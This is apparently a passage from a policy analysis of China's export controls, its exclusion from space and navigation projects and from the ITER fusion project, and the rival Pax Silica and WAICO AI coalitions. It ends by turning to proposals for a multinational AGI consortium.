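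The suspension until 27 January 2027 covers only the second clause of the ministry's Announcement No. 46 of December 2024. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), under that clause China would in principle refuse to sell American buyers dual-use goods involving superhard materials, gallium, germanium or antimony, and would check graphite buyers more strictly. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the first clause, which bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes, is still in force.

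The announcement also makes companies in any country liable if they break its rules by passing Chinese-origin items to Americans. This presumably still applies to goods for the American military.

The wider rare earth rules of October 2025 are suspended only until 10 January. *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026), from the Indian business newsletter Makhana Mornings, lists the six notices involved. They cover certain rare earths and processing technology, superhard materials, goods for making batteries, and some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths or technology.

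| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to the American military (December 2024) | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities (April 2025) | Suspended for two months from 10 November; exporters still need licences |
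| Six notices on rare earths, batteries and superhard materials (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The April 2025 licensing rules matter most to many manufacturers because they cover dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets for electric vehicles and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China never suspended these rules. The suspensions therefore removed the threat of much wider controls but left China's main rare earth licensing system in place.

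### The draft AI technology catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with permission. China has revised this catalogue, which is separate from the dual-use list, several times since 2001. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26. Twenty-three of the 40 concern artificial intelligence, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

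The proposed bans cover the core technology of large AI models trained on important sensitive national data. They also cover AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. The restricted technologies include designs for AI chips that stack components in layers.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, for example through open-source releases or academic papers. Many Chinese companies publish their models, so the rules would affect those models less than unreleased ones. The draft would also automatically approve some licensing deals that do not transfer ownership.

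As of early December 2026, the catalogue is still a draft. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that this temporary requirement began immediately and will last until the final catalogue takes effect.

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country. The solar items suggest that retaliation is not the only motive, since China leads the world in solar manufacturing and has reason to protect that lead. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests, but he also complained that other countries hold back China's research while trying to "cherry-pick" its best technology.

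### The obligations that came first

China would probably have needed a better export control law even without a dispute with the United States. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control exports that could help others acquire weapons of mass destruction. Perkins Coie's *China's Draft of the Export Control Law* (2019) links the law to China's duties as a permanent member of the Council and a party to several treaties, and to regular criticism that China had failed to stop illegal exports. *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020), a briefing for the US Congress, says the law achieved China's longstanding goal of combining several ministries' powers in one framework.

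The ministry published its first draft of the export control law in June 2017, before the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE and the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018. In *China Releases Draft Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2017), Covington expected the draft to bring China's system somewhat closer to those of other countries. German industry had criticised the first draft but found the second much closer to international standards, according to BDI's *China's Export Control* (2020). These drafts are hard to explain as simply a reaction to exclusion or to the chip controls.

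But the law's first draft, from the Ministry of Commerce, also allowed retaliation, with Article 9 letting China answer "discriminatory" export controls with similar measures. This clause came before the measures of 2018, but it could still have been a response to denial, because American restrictions on China were already decades old.

The drafters removed the clause in 2019. Frank Pan, a trade lawyer in Shanghai, told the South China Morning Post that the government removed it to reduce hostility with the United States. The final law of October 2020 restored the clause in terms that Hogan Lovells considered broader. Between the removal and the final law, the United States had tightened its controls on the Chinese technology company Huawei.

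American pressure also seems to have sped up the law. DLA Piper says China accelerated its work because foreign governments were increasingly penalising Chinese companies. China's legislative plans fit this account. The bill moved from a backup project in 2018 to the main list in 2019, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*.

International obligations therefore explain why China wanted an export control law, but American restrictions better explain why the law includes powers to retaliate and why it passed so quickly.

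### What set off the measures

China announced its December 2024 ban one day after new American chip controls, and its April 2025 rare earth licensing requirements two days after American tariffs. Officials can prepare such measures in advance and wait for an occasion, so the timing is better evidence of what triggered the measures than of why China wanted the power to impose them.

On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. On 9 October, China widened its rare earth controls and included a similar 50 percent rule. In Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui argues that China was reciprocating rather than escalating.

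The American rule probably explains the timing of China's measure, and China clearly copied part of it. But the 2024 regulations had already given China the power to apply its controls abroad. China also went further than the American rule by covering foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, whoever sold them.

Disputes over Taiwan explain China's measures against Japan, and at least partly explain those against European companies. Japan restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, but China's ban of January 2026 followed remarks on Taiwan by Japan's prime minister. China has thus used export controls in disputes that had little to do with the clubs or access to technology.

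### Why denial explains more than exclusion

The timing of China's export controls suggests that exclusion was not their main cause. The Missile Technology Control Regime failed to admit China in 2004, but China did not publish the first draft of its export control law until 2017 and began its campaign of mineral controls in 2023. It was a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group throughout this period. Its measures followed American technology restrictions and tariffs, and disputes over Taiwan, rather than setbacks in the clubs.

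China's terms for suspending its controls are further evidence. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls, and its tariff commission extended a pause in most of its extra tariffs on American goods the same day. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes both as part of negotiations over a lasting trade deal. China did not ask to join any export control club in either announcement.

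Qiao-Franco and colleagues similarly think that China built its export control system gradually, in response to what it saw as American use of trade links as a weapon. They see the system's main aim as deterring and coercing other countries in economic conflicts, with industrial policy as a secondary benefit. SIPRI adds that by 2019 Chinese commentators were already worried that foreigners were using China's rare earths to make products that would help contain China.

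Admitting China to Wassenaar would not have prevented the American chip controls, because the United States adopted them outside it. China might have restricted its mineral exports in the same way even as a member.

Exclusion may still have contributed to China's decision to build its own controls. Chinese officials often treat the clubs and American export controls as parts of one system. The Dutch government used Wassenaar's list to require a licence to export the lithography machine that China never received. After repeatedly failing to join, some officials may have concluded that they could not change the system from within. No published Chinese record shows how much this mattered, and SIPRI's account of the debate inside China focuses on national security and American dominance rather than membership.

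Neither grievance would have led to such effective controls without China's control over the supply of important materials. Global Rift puts China's share of rare earth refining at more than 90%. India was also outside the clubs for decades and could not buy many nuclear goods, but it had no comparable leverage over other countries' industries and bargained for nuclear trade instead.

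## Whether sharing capabilities provokes rivals more than withholding exports does

China responded to American chip controls with export controls of its own, but it has never founded a club to rival the Western export control clubs. One possible reason is that these clubs do little harm to rivals. They are restraint regimes, whose members agree to withhold something from third parties, whereas members of a capability-pooling club combine money, talent or technology to build something that outsiders do not get. If rivals tolerate restraint regimes but compete with capability-pooling clubs, China's tolerance of the export control clubs is a poor guide to how it would respond to a joint AGI project.

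The argument depends on relative power. When members of the missile regime refuse to sell rocket parts to a third country, they don't gain power relative to China. China may benefit, because fewer countries near it acquire missiles and its own companies can sell to buyers that members have turned away. It can also copy the clubs' lists without joining. Pooling capabilities makes members stronger and every outsider relatively weaker, even if the members have no hostile purpose.

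### An invented example

Suppose a club's members have a combined capability of 10 in some field that matters for national power, and China has 8. China's share of the total is 8/18, or 44%.

If the members pool their work and raise their capability to 14, China's capability stays at 8, but its share falls to 8/22, or 36%. A rival effort that adds 3 to China's capability brings its share back to 11/25, or 44%. If the burden of this effort is as bad for China as losing 4 points of share, the effort is worth making because it recovers nearly 8 points.

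If the members only withhold exports from third parties, the capabilities stay at 10 and 8, and China's share stays at 44%. China could found a rival export control club, but agreeing with partners on what to refuse other buyers would not add to its capability, so it would pay for the organisation and gain nothing.

The example also assumes that China minds losing share more than it values gaining it. Adding 3 would raise China's share by about 8 points, from 44% to 52%, even if nobody had pooled anything, so a government that simply wanted the largest possible share would make the effort whatever the club did. But if each point above the original 44% is worth only 0.4 of a point below it, those 8 points are worth about 3. The burden of the effort is equivalent to 4, so China would not make it unprovoked.

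Members can also use a control list against China. If the denied goods cut China's capability from 8 to 6, its share falls to 6/16, or 37.5%, which is nearly as bad for China as the pool. If China then develops substitutes that restore the lost 2, it regains about 7 percentage points, so the substitutes are also worth a cost of 4.

Finally, the members could let China into the pool. If the shared work adds 4 to each side, China ends up with 12 against the club's 14.

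| Situation | Club | China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Members pool without China | 14 | 8 | 36% |
| Members pool without China, and China adds 3 | 14 | 11 | 44% |
| Members withhold exports from third parties | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Members withhold exports from China | 10 | 6 | 37.5% |
| Members withhold exports from China, and China makes substitutes | 10 | 8 | 44% |
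| Members pool with China | 14 | 12 | 46% |

How much the members lose by admitting China depends on what it would do if they kept it out. They would hold 54% of the total if they admitted it. With China excluded, they would hold 64% if it stayed passive and 56% if it responded with a rival effort. Admitting China therefore lowers their share by 10 percentage points if it would otherwise have stayed passive, but by only 2 if it would have started a rival effort.

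### The space station

The United States proposed an international space station in 1984 and built it with Russia, Japan, Canada and European countries. The partners pooled modules, rockets and crews, and launched the first module in November 1998. *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology* (Hung 2022) puts the cost of developing and building the station at $150 billion, most of it paid by the United States. By October 2021, people from 19 countries had visited the station, but nobody from China had.

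China wanted to join the International Space Station. In 2004 Zaborsky described participation as a possible bargaining chip in talks on China's entry into the Missile Technology Control Regime. Some experts thought joint work would also show the United States how the military and civilian sides of China's rocket programme fitted together. American officials were unenthusiastic and said Chinese technology was "not mature", though Zaborsky suspected they were really worried about its military use. In October 2007 Li Xueyong, a Chinese vice minister of science and technology, said China hoped to become the station's seventeenth partner.

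In April 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Frank Wolf, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw NASA's funding. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors, unless Congress specifically authorises it. Congress later allowed exceptions for activities that NASA certifies pose no risk of transferring sensitive technology and involve no officials implicated in human rights abuses.

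The Wolf Amendment does not mention the space station. The Aerospace Corporation (2025), an American research organisation, notes that the United States had just finished assembling the station when Congress passed the amendment. By then China could have used the station but was largely too late to help build it. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* says that the amendment has discouraged nearly all cooperation between NASA and China, though it is not an explicit ban. Congress has kept it in force. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China identified hundreds of NASA-supported publications that might have violated it (*Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security*, 2026).

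Some analysts think exclusion provoked China into building its own space station, Tiangong. CSIS, an American think tank, argued that being left out "pushed China to develop parallel capabilities on its own". Chang (2024), in *Space Race 2031*, calls Tiangong "a natural product of the Wolf Amendment".

The dates do not support this. China's government approved a three-step plan for human spaceflight on 21 September 1992, according to *China's Manned Space* (Yang, 2011), a presentation by a programme official. The third step was a space station (China Manned Space Agency, *Progress and International Cooperation*, 2021). China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* traces the goal to an earlier national high-technology project.

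China launched Tiangong-1, a small test station, in September 2011, only five months after the amendment. It had already published its design for a permanent station with a core module and two laboratories, planned for completion in about ten years, according to Scientific American's *China Unveils Its Space Station*. It launched the core module in April 2021. Hung concludes that China's long-standing plans determined the pace, although humiliation may have contributed.

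The Wolf Amendment therefore cannot be the origin of Tiangong, but China's exclusion from American space work began before the amendment. Before 2011, NASA scientists avoided Chinese colleagues because export rules could treat a conversation at a conference as an illegal transfer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*. By 1992 the United States had also been planning a space station with foreign partners for eight years, and China was not one of them.

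A wish for recognition may have driven China's earlier space projects. Kulacki and Lewis's *A Place for One's Mat* used Chinese sources to study the country's first satellite, first communications satellite and first human spaceflight. It found that China saw each as necessary for joining the countries that set the rules in space. Chinese engineers use the title phrase, roughly "a seat at the table", for this aim, according to Arms Control Wonk's *A Place For One's Mat* (2009). If the same motive lay behind Tiangong, an early invitation to the international station might have made a separate one less urgent. But the study covers events only up to 2003, so it is only indirect evidence about Tiangong.

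### Two projects on the Moon

China's Tiangong space station began as a national project rather than a club. In 2019 Todd Harrison of CSIS warned a US commission that excluding China might lead it to build "an alternative coalition for space exploration". The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords on 13 October 2020. Five months later, on 9 March 2021, China and Russia signed a memorandum on building a research station on the Moon or in orbit around it, according to Axios' *Russia and China want to build a Moon station together* (2021).

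Asia Times suggests that the China-Russia station can be seen as a response to the two countries' exclusion from the Artemis Accords. But any government may sign the Accords, which are ten principles on matters such as transparency, emergency help and space resources (SpacePolicyOnline, *Serbia, Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70*, 2026). Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, 2026).

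Countries pool their capabilities through the Artemis programme, NASA's effort to return people to the Moon and keep them there. To join, a country signs a separate agreement with NASA that sets out what it will contribute and receive, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Lunar Space Cooperation Initiatives* (2024). The Wolf Amendment forbids NASA to make such an agreement with China without special permission, so China is shut out of the programme whatever its position on the Accords.

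China wanted a shared lunar base before the Accords existed. According to David's *China Details Future Moon Plans, Including Polar Research Station*, Wu Yanhua, deputy head of China's space agency, said in January 2019 that the Chang'e 8 mission would help test technology for "a joint lunar base shared by multiple countries". That was 21 months before the Accords but almost eight years after the Wolf Amendment, so exclusion from American projects may still have influenced the plan.

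The lunar station is the closest China has come to founding a rival club in any of these fields. China and Russia published a guide for partners in June 2021, and in 2023 China described plans for an organisation to manage the cooperation. Thirteen countries now take part. The Chinese and Russian space agencies have also agreed to build an automated nuclear power plant on the Moon by 2035, according to the German broadcaster DW. China has recruited partners to build the station, which it never did to control exports. Of the space cases, this one best supports the argument that pooling provokes rival clubs.

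It is not strong support, however, because countries can join both projects. Senegal, Serbia and Thailand have joined both the Accords and the lunar station. Mike Gold, who helped draft the Accords, welcomed this and told SpacePolicyOnline that NASA was inviting every signatory to help develop its Moon base. Comparing the Accords' 77 signatories with the station's 13 partners would also be misleading, since a government can sign the Accords without contributing anything to a mission.

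China may have wanted partners for reasons unrelated to exclusion, such as prestige or sharing the cost. A government planning an expensive base would have these reasons even if no other country were planning one.

### Galileo and BeiDou

Europe admitted China to Galileo, its satellite navigation system, and then reduced China's role. Formal talks began in March 2003. The two sides signed an agreement in Beijing on 30 October, and China pledged €200 million, according to Down To Earth's *The stakes just got higher* (2003). A year later a Chinese agency joined the Galileo Joint Undertaking, which managed the system's development. China had set aside €70 million of its pledge for the development phase, according to Times Higher Education's *China and Europe*.

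The Council of the European Union's *Cooperation Agreement on a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2003) shows how much Europe was willing to share with China. It opened research, manufacturing, training and market development to cooperation. It excluded the Public Regulated Service (an encrypted signal for governments), the system's security features and classified information, all of which would have needed a separate agreement. China also accepted that it might need the Galileo security authority's permission to export sensitive items to other countries, so the sharing arrangement included some export restraint of its own.

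By 2007 China had lost its part in major decisions about Galileo. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* attributes this to European security concerns and the collapse of a plan to finance the project with public and private money. At a later meeting in Brussels, Gongling Sun, the European representative of a state-owned Chinese space company, said, "we were invited, and then we were uninvited." A European Commission official acknowledged at the same meeting that Chinese participation in EU research had fallen in all areas.

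China had its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, before its dispute with the EU over Galileo. In their 2003 agreement, the EU and China recognised the "advanced state" of China's work on satellite navigation, and BeiDou in particular. They also promised to promote adequate radio frequencies for both Galileo and BeiDou, so they expected two systems. By 2007 China had begun developing a second generation, BeiDou-2, according to *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System*. China's reduced role in Galileo may have strengthened its case for having its own system, but did not prompt it to start building one.

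Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system also suggests that China would have built BeiDou anyway. The United States already let anyone use GPS for free, and American analysts asked why Europe would spend €3.6 billion to duplicate it. If American allies wanted an independent system even though nobody had shut them out of GPS, China had at least as much reason to want one.

The dispute may have affected how China designed BeiDou. By 2009 China had announced plans to transmit on the frequencies Europe wanted for its encrypted service. Sharing frequencies makes it hard for either side to jam the other's signal without disturbing its own. European officials called the overlap "a major problem for the security of the EU". Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, thought China was reacting to its treatment over Galileo.

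Weeden's explanation is plausible but unproven. Suitable frequencies are scarce, so China could have wanted these for technical reasons. Still, the overlap affected the service Europe had held back rather than the open signal that anyone can use. That fits the argument about relative power, since an open signal does little to weaken outsiders.

### ITER, a pool with rivals inside

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows that a club that pools capabilities can include rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union started the project in the mid-1980s, during the Cold War, according to *China joins search for fusion energy*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Canada, Japan, Russia and the European Atomic Energy Community began talks on building the reactor in November 2001. The European Commission says China and the United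 States joined the talks in February 2003. China had offered to cover about 10% of the budget, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *USA and China join ITER international cooperation* (2003).

China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*. Europe pays 45.6% of the reactor's construction costs, and the other six members split the rest equally, at about 9% each. All seven share the experimental results and any intellectual property, according to ITER. China therefore has the same cost share and the same access to results as the United States. The treaty also has an article on peaceful uses and non-proliferation, according to the text published by Fusion for Energy (2006), the EU body that manages Europe's contribution.

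China continued its own fusion research after it joined ITER. It runs an experimental reactor in Hefei, where the institute that does most of China's work for ITER is also based. Xinhua reported in January 2025 that the reactor had set a record (*Chinese artificial sun sets new record*).

Admitting a rival may remove its grievance at being left out, but it doesn't stop the rival from competing. In the invented example, if China joined the pool and still added 3 of its own, it would have 15 to the other members' 14, or 52% of the total. ITER's members share their results, so each can use the project to strengthen its own programme.

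That risk was easier to accept in fusion than in space. Members plan 20 years of experiments on the reactor, so the technology they shared was not ready for use. The United States also could not keep China out in 2003, because both countries entered the negotiations in the same month. It could refuse new partners on the space station, which it had led from the start.

### Pooling compared with denial

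| Project | What members pooled | China's position | China's own programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | Modules, rockets, crews and research | Asked to join in 2007; legal limits on NASA since 2011 | Station plan approved in 1992; core module launched in 2021 |
| Artemis | Moon missions, through agreements with NASA | Shut out by the 2011 law | Idea of a shared base by January 2019; agreement with Russia in March 2021 |
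| Galileo | Money, research and manufacturing | Joined in 2003; out of major decisions by 2007 | BeiDou already advanced in 2003 |
| ITER | Construction, results and intellectual property | Full member since the 2006 agreement | Runs its own reactor alongside ITER |

China's space station and BeiDou navigation projects both began before the exclusion that supposedly provoked them. The lunar station is the only doubtful case, because China announced it after years of exclusion from NASA's projects. If exclusion had any effect in these cases, it more likely changed China's choice of partners, its timetable or details such as BeiDou's frequencies than its decision to build.

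China has reacted more sharply to being denied exports than to other countries sharing capabilities without it. It responded to the American chip controls but took no comparable measure against the partners in the space station or Artemis. Beijing also regards Wassenaar as a tool of containment, although that club names no target and its members pool no capabilities. The claim that sharing capabilities provokes rivals more than withholding exports does is therefore too simple.

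China's reactions may depend more on whether it loses something it already has. American chip controls cut off goods that Chinese companies were already buying, and Europe took away a say in Galileo that China had been promised in return for its money. The space station's partners only withheld a place China had never had. This fits the assumption in the invented example that China minds losing share more than it values gaining it. But chips matter far more to China's economy than the space station, which could explain the stronger reaction equally well.

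Relations between governments may also determine both whether members admit a rival and how hard the rival competes. In a debate on the Wolf Amendment that The Space Review reported, Dean Cheng of the Potomac Institute, an American think tank, argued that the 1975 docking of American and Soviet spacecraft was "a product of détente", not its cause. If he is right, some of ITER's harmony may come from the conditions that let China join.

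Good relations cannot be the whole explanation, however. In 2003 and 2004 the United States negotiated with China over an experimental fusion reactor while showing little interest in having China on the space station. Relations were the same in both cases, but rockets that carry astronauts have much in common with missiles, and the reactor posed no such immediate threat.

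## What two competing AI coalitions show so far

China planned its space station and lunar base over many years, which makes it hard to tell what provoked them. Two AI coalitions offer a more recent test. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed WAICO before Pax Silica existed, and the two organisations have little in common beyond their subject. Both facts count against the common account that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica.

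### What Pax Silica's members promise and receive

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and the most advanced AI models. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" in these fields and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the technology. They also intend to cooperate on investment security and enforcing their own rules for protecting sensitive technology.

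These are statements of intent. The declaration has no control list, licensing guidelines or voting rule, so Pax Silica is not an export control club like Wassenaar. It could become more restrictive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some commentators see it as a club whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, although the State Department has always described it as mainly about AI.

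Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology and infrastructure on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups, including one on technology security, and that unauthorised technology transfer was among their concerns. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that they imposed no immediate trade restrictions.

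Pax Silica's members have pooled few resources so far. They get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add more. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this money Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but as of mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won the award.

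Even if the department spends all $250 million, that is about one six-hundredth of the cost of the International Space Station. The declaration lists advanced AI models as a field for partnership but does not create a joint laboratory or a shared model.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly in 2026. Nine new parties joined at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Commission signed for the European Union the same day. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes complaints that it is non-binding, lacks focus, and leaves out Canada and Mexico.

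At the summit, 35 economies, including Pax Silica members, also signed a looser "AI Opportunity" statement. They agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to widen access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

Accounts of Pax Silica's purpose differ. At the launch, the State Department called it a "positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", in a statement quoted by LatestLY. But the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes a coalition meant to compete with China, and Reuters reported in August that the United States hoped to "starve China of resources" in the AI race. Beijing therefore had reason to see Pax Silica as hostile, even though its members had pooled little and had not agreed on common export controls.

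### What WAICO offers and who may join

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, that promotes international cooperation on AI and its governance "for the benefit of all humanity". The founding agreement sets rules for membership and decision-making, but official summaries do not explain how WAICO will vote or admit new members.

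WAICO's priorities resemble those of a development agency. Xinhua reported in July 2026 that the organisation would first help developing countries build AI skills through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It would also match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, encourage open-source software, and support the United Nations' role in governing AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards to this list.

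President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather forecasting system for 30 of them, according to IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026).

WAICO's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), but most are African and Asian countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Laos. Eight more governments, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August WAICO had 38 members.

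Xinhua's report stressed that membership would not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development.

### Which came first

The dates rule out the simplest version of the provocation story.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang proposes WAICO |
| 1 November 2025 | Xi promotes the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration |
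| 25 June 2026 | The EU and others join Pax Silica |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement |
| 14 August 2026 | Reuters reports a draft American letter telling countries to choose |
| 15 November 2026 | Ten Pax Silica members sign the San Francisco Declaration |

Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026), a post on a data visualisation site, is one example of the common account. It dates Pax Silica to December 2025 and claims that "China answered in July 2026". This compares one coalition's launch with the other's signing ceremony and omits Li's proposal, which came four and a half months before Pax Silica. The post also counts Vietnam among the countries that had not chosen a side, although Vietnam had signed the WAICO agreement four weeks earlier.

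Pax Silica could still have made China move faster, and in June 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China was "accelerating" WAICO's establishment. But any change to the plan is hard to see. The founders signed the agreement on the eve of the 2026 World AI Conference, a natural date for an initiative that Li had proposed at the previous year's conference. The main features that Chinese officials described in 2025, open membership and work on common standards, remained in 2026.

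Earlier American restrictions are a more plausible cause. The United States had been limiting China's access to advanced chips for years when Li proposed WAICO, and Chinese officials presented it as a remedy for countries shut out of AI. However, China had already suggested a similar "new global regime" at the United Nations in April 2022, well after the first restrictions but six months before the broad American chip controls of that October.

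WAICO's membership is also a poor fit for an organisation meant to make up for the chip controls. Togo, Laos and Dominica cannot sell China the chips or chipmaking machines it has lost access to. They can offer customers for Chinese AI models, votes in international bodies and support for Chinese technical standards. China would have wanted these even without the chip controls, although the controls probably made them more valuable.

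China may also have provoked the United States. It widened its rare earth controls two months before the launch of Pax Silica, which the State Department said aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies". But those controls had followed an American measure, so each government can point to an earlier act by the other.

### The letter telling countries to choose

The clearest reaction by one coalition to the other has come from Washington. On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity statement. According to the draft, a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not mention China or WAICO.

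Kazakhstan had caused particular alarm. It joined Pax Silica in June, becoming the first member from Central Asia, and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Reuters knew of no other country in both coalitions.

China's embassy in Washington replied that China opposed politicising trade and technology and that "such actions will only stifle global AI advances". Li Yong, of the China Society for WTO Studies, told Global Times that Washington was "drawing a digital curtain" to split the market in two, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

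Later in August, The Next Web reported that the letter was still unsent. Nothing published by early December confirms that the State Department has sent it or that Kazakhstan has left either organisation.

The most recent full member counts also date from the summer, when WAICO had 38 members and Pax Silica had about 25, depending on how one counts Taiwan and the EU. Lithuania said in September that it planned to join Pax Silica, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026), so Pax Silica may have grown since.

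If Washington does send the letter, it will be hard to enforce against Kazakhstan, the country that prompted it. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* that Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. Expelling it would cost Pax Silica one of the suppliers it needs to depend less on China, and Kazakhstan would lose access to investments that have barely begun. NASA, by contrast, accepts such double membership in lunar programs.

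Many governments may never face a hard choice between the two coalitions. Shkurti Özdemir (2026), in *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, argues that they recruit from different levels of the same supply chain rather than from opposing ideological camps. This is true of chips but less so of minerals. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, and China is the only comparable chipmaker in WAICO. Among mineral producers, Indonesia, the dominant source of nickel, joined WAICO, while Voronoi lists Chile, a major producer of copper and lithium, in Pax Silica. The coalitions are most likely to compete for mineral producers like these.

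### Whether WAICO is a rival club

WAICO's members have not agreed to withhold anything from anyone, so it is not a rival to the export control clubs. China proposed WAICO before Pax Silica existed, which means it did not do so to compete with Pax Silica.

WAICO competes with the West for influence over how countries use and regulate AI. Outlook Business described Li's July 2025 proposal as a move to counter Western dominance of AI governance, and a body that harmonises technical standards could make Chinese systems easier to sell. But competing for influence doesn't require excluding anyone, and WAICO is better described as an open forum led by China, much closer to China's campaign at the United Nations than to a club of suppliers.

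WAICO could start to look more like a rival club if its members began developing AI systems together and kept the results from outsiders, or if China made membership a condition for using its best models. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of those models. Those limits would be national export controls, and official summaries of the WAICO agreement do not mention any exemption for members.

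American policy could also push WAICO in that direction. A government can now join it with little risk to its relations with Washington. If joining meant giving up Pax Silica, WAICO would attract mainly countries that had already decided against the United States, and they would have less reason to keep it open to American partners.

The two coalitions are therefore weak evidence about whether pooling money and technology provokes rivals. Pax Silica's members have combined too little of either to make China much weaker by comparison, and China was already working on the organisation that was supposedly its response. A fairer test would need an American-led group that had built something China wanted and lacked.

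## What the precedents imply for a joint AGI project

No American-led group has yet built an AI system that China wants and cannot get, but researchers have designed several such groups. In these AGI consortia, member states would pool their capabilities to develop AGI together. Most of the designs would also limit the AI that other countries may develop. The export control clubs regulate what a country sells, not what it builds for itself, so they never asked China to accept such limits.

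### Who would build and who would hold back

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving one highly secure international facility a monopoly on advanced AI. Every signatory would ban training runs elsewhere that exceeded a set amount of computing power. Members would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that did not sign or did not comply. The United States and China could champion the project together. But Hausenloy and colleagues wanted broad participation in the ban and narrow participation in the most advanced research, so a country might have to stop its own work without seeing inside the facility. They did not address whether the plan was politically feasible.

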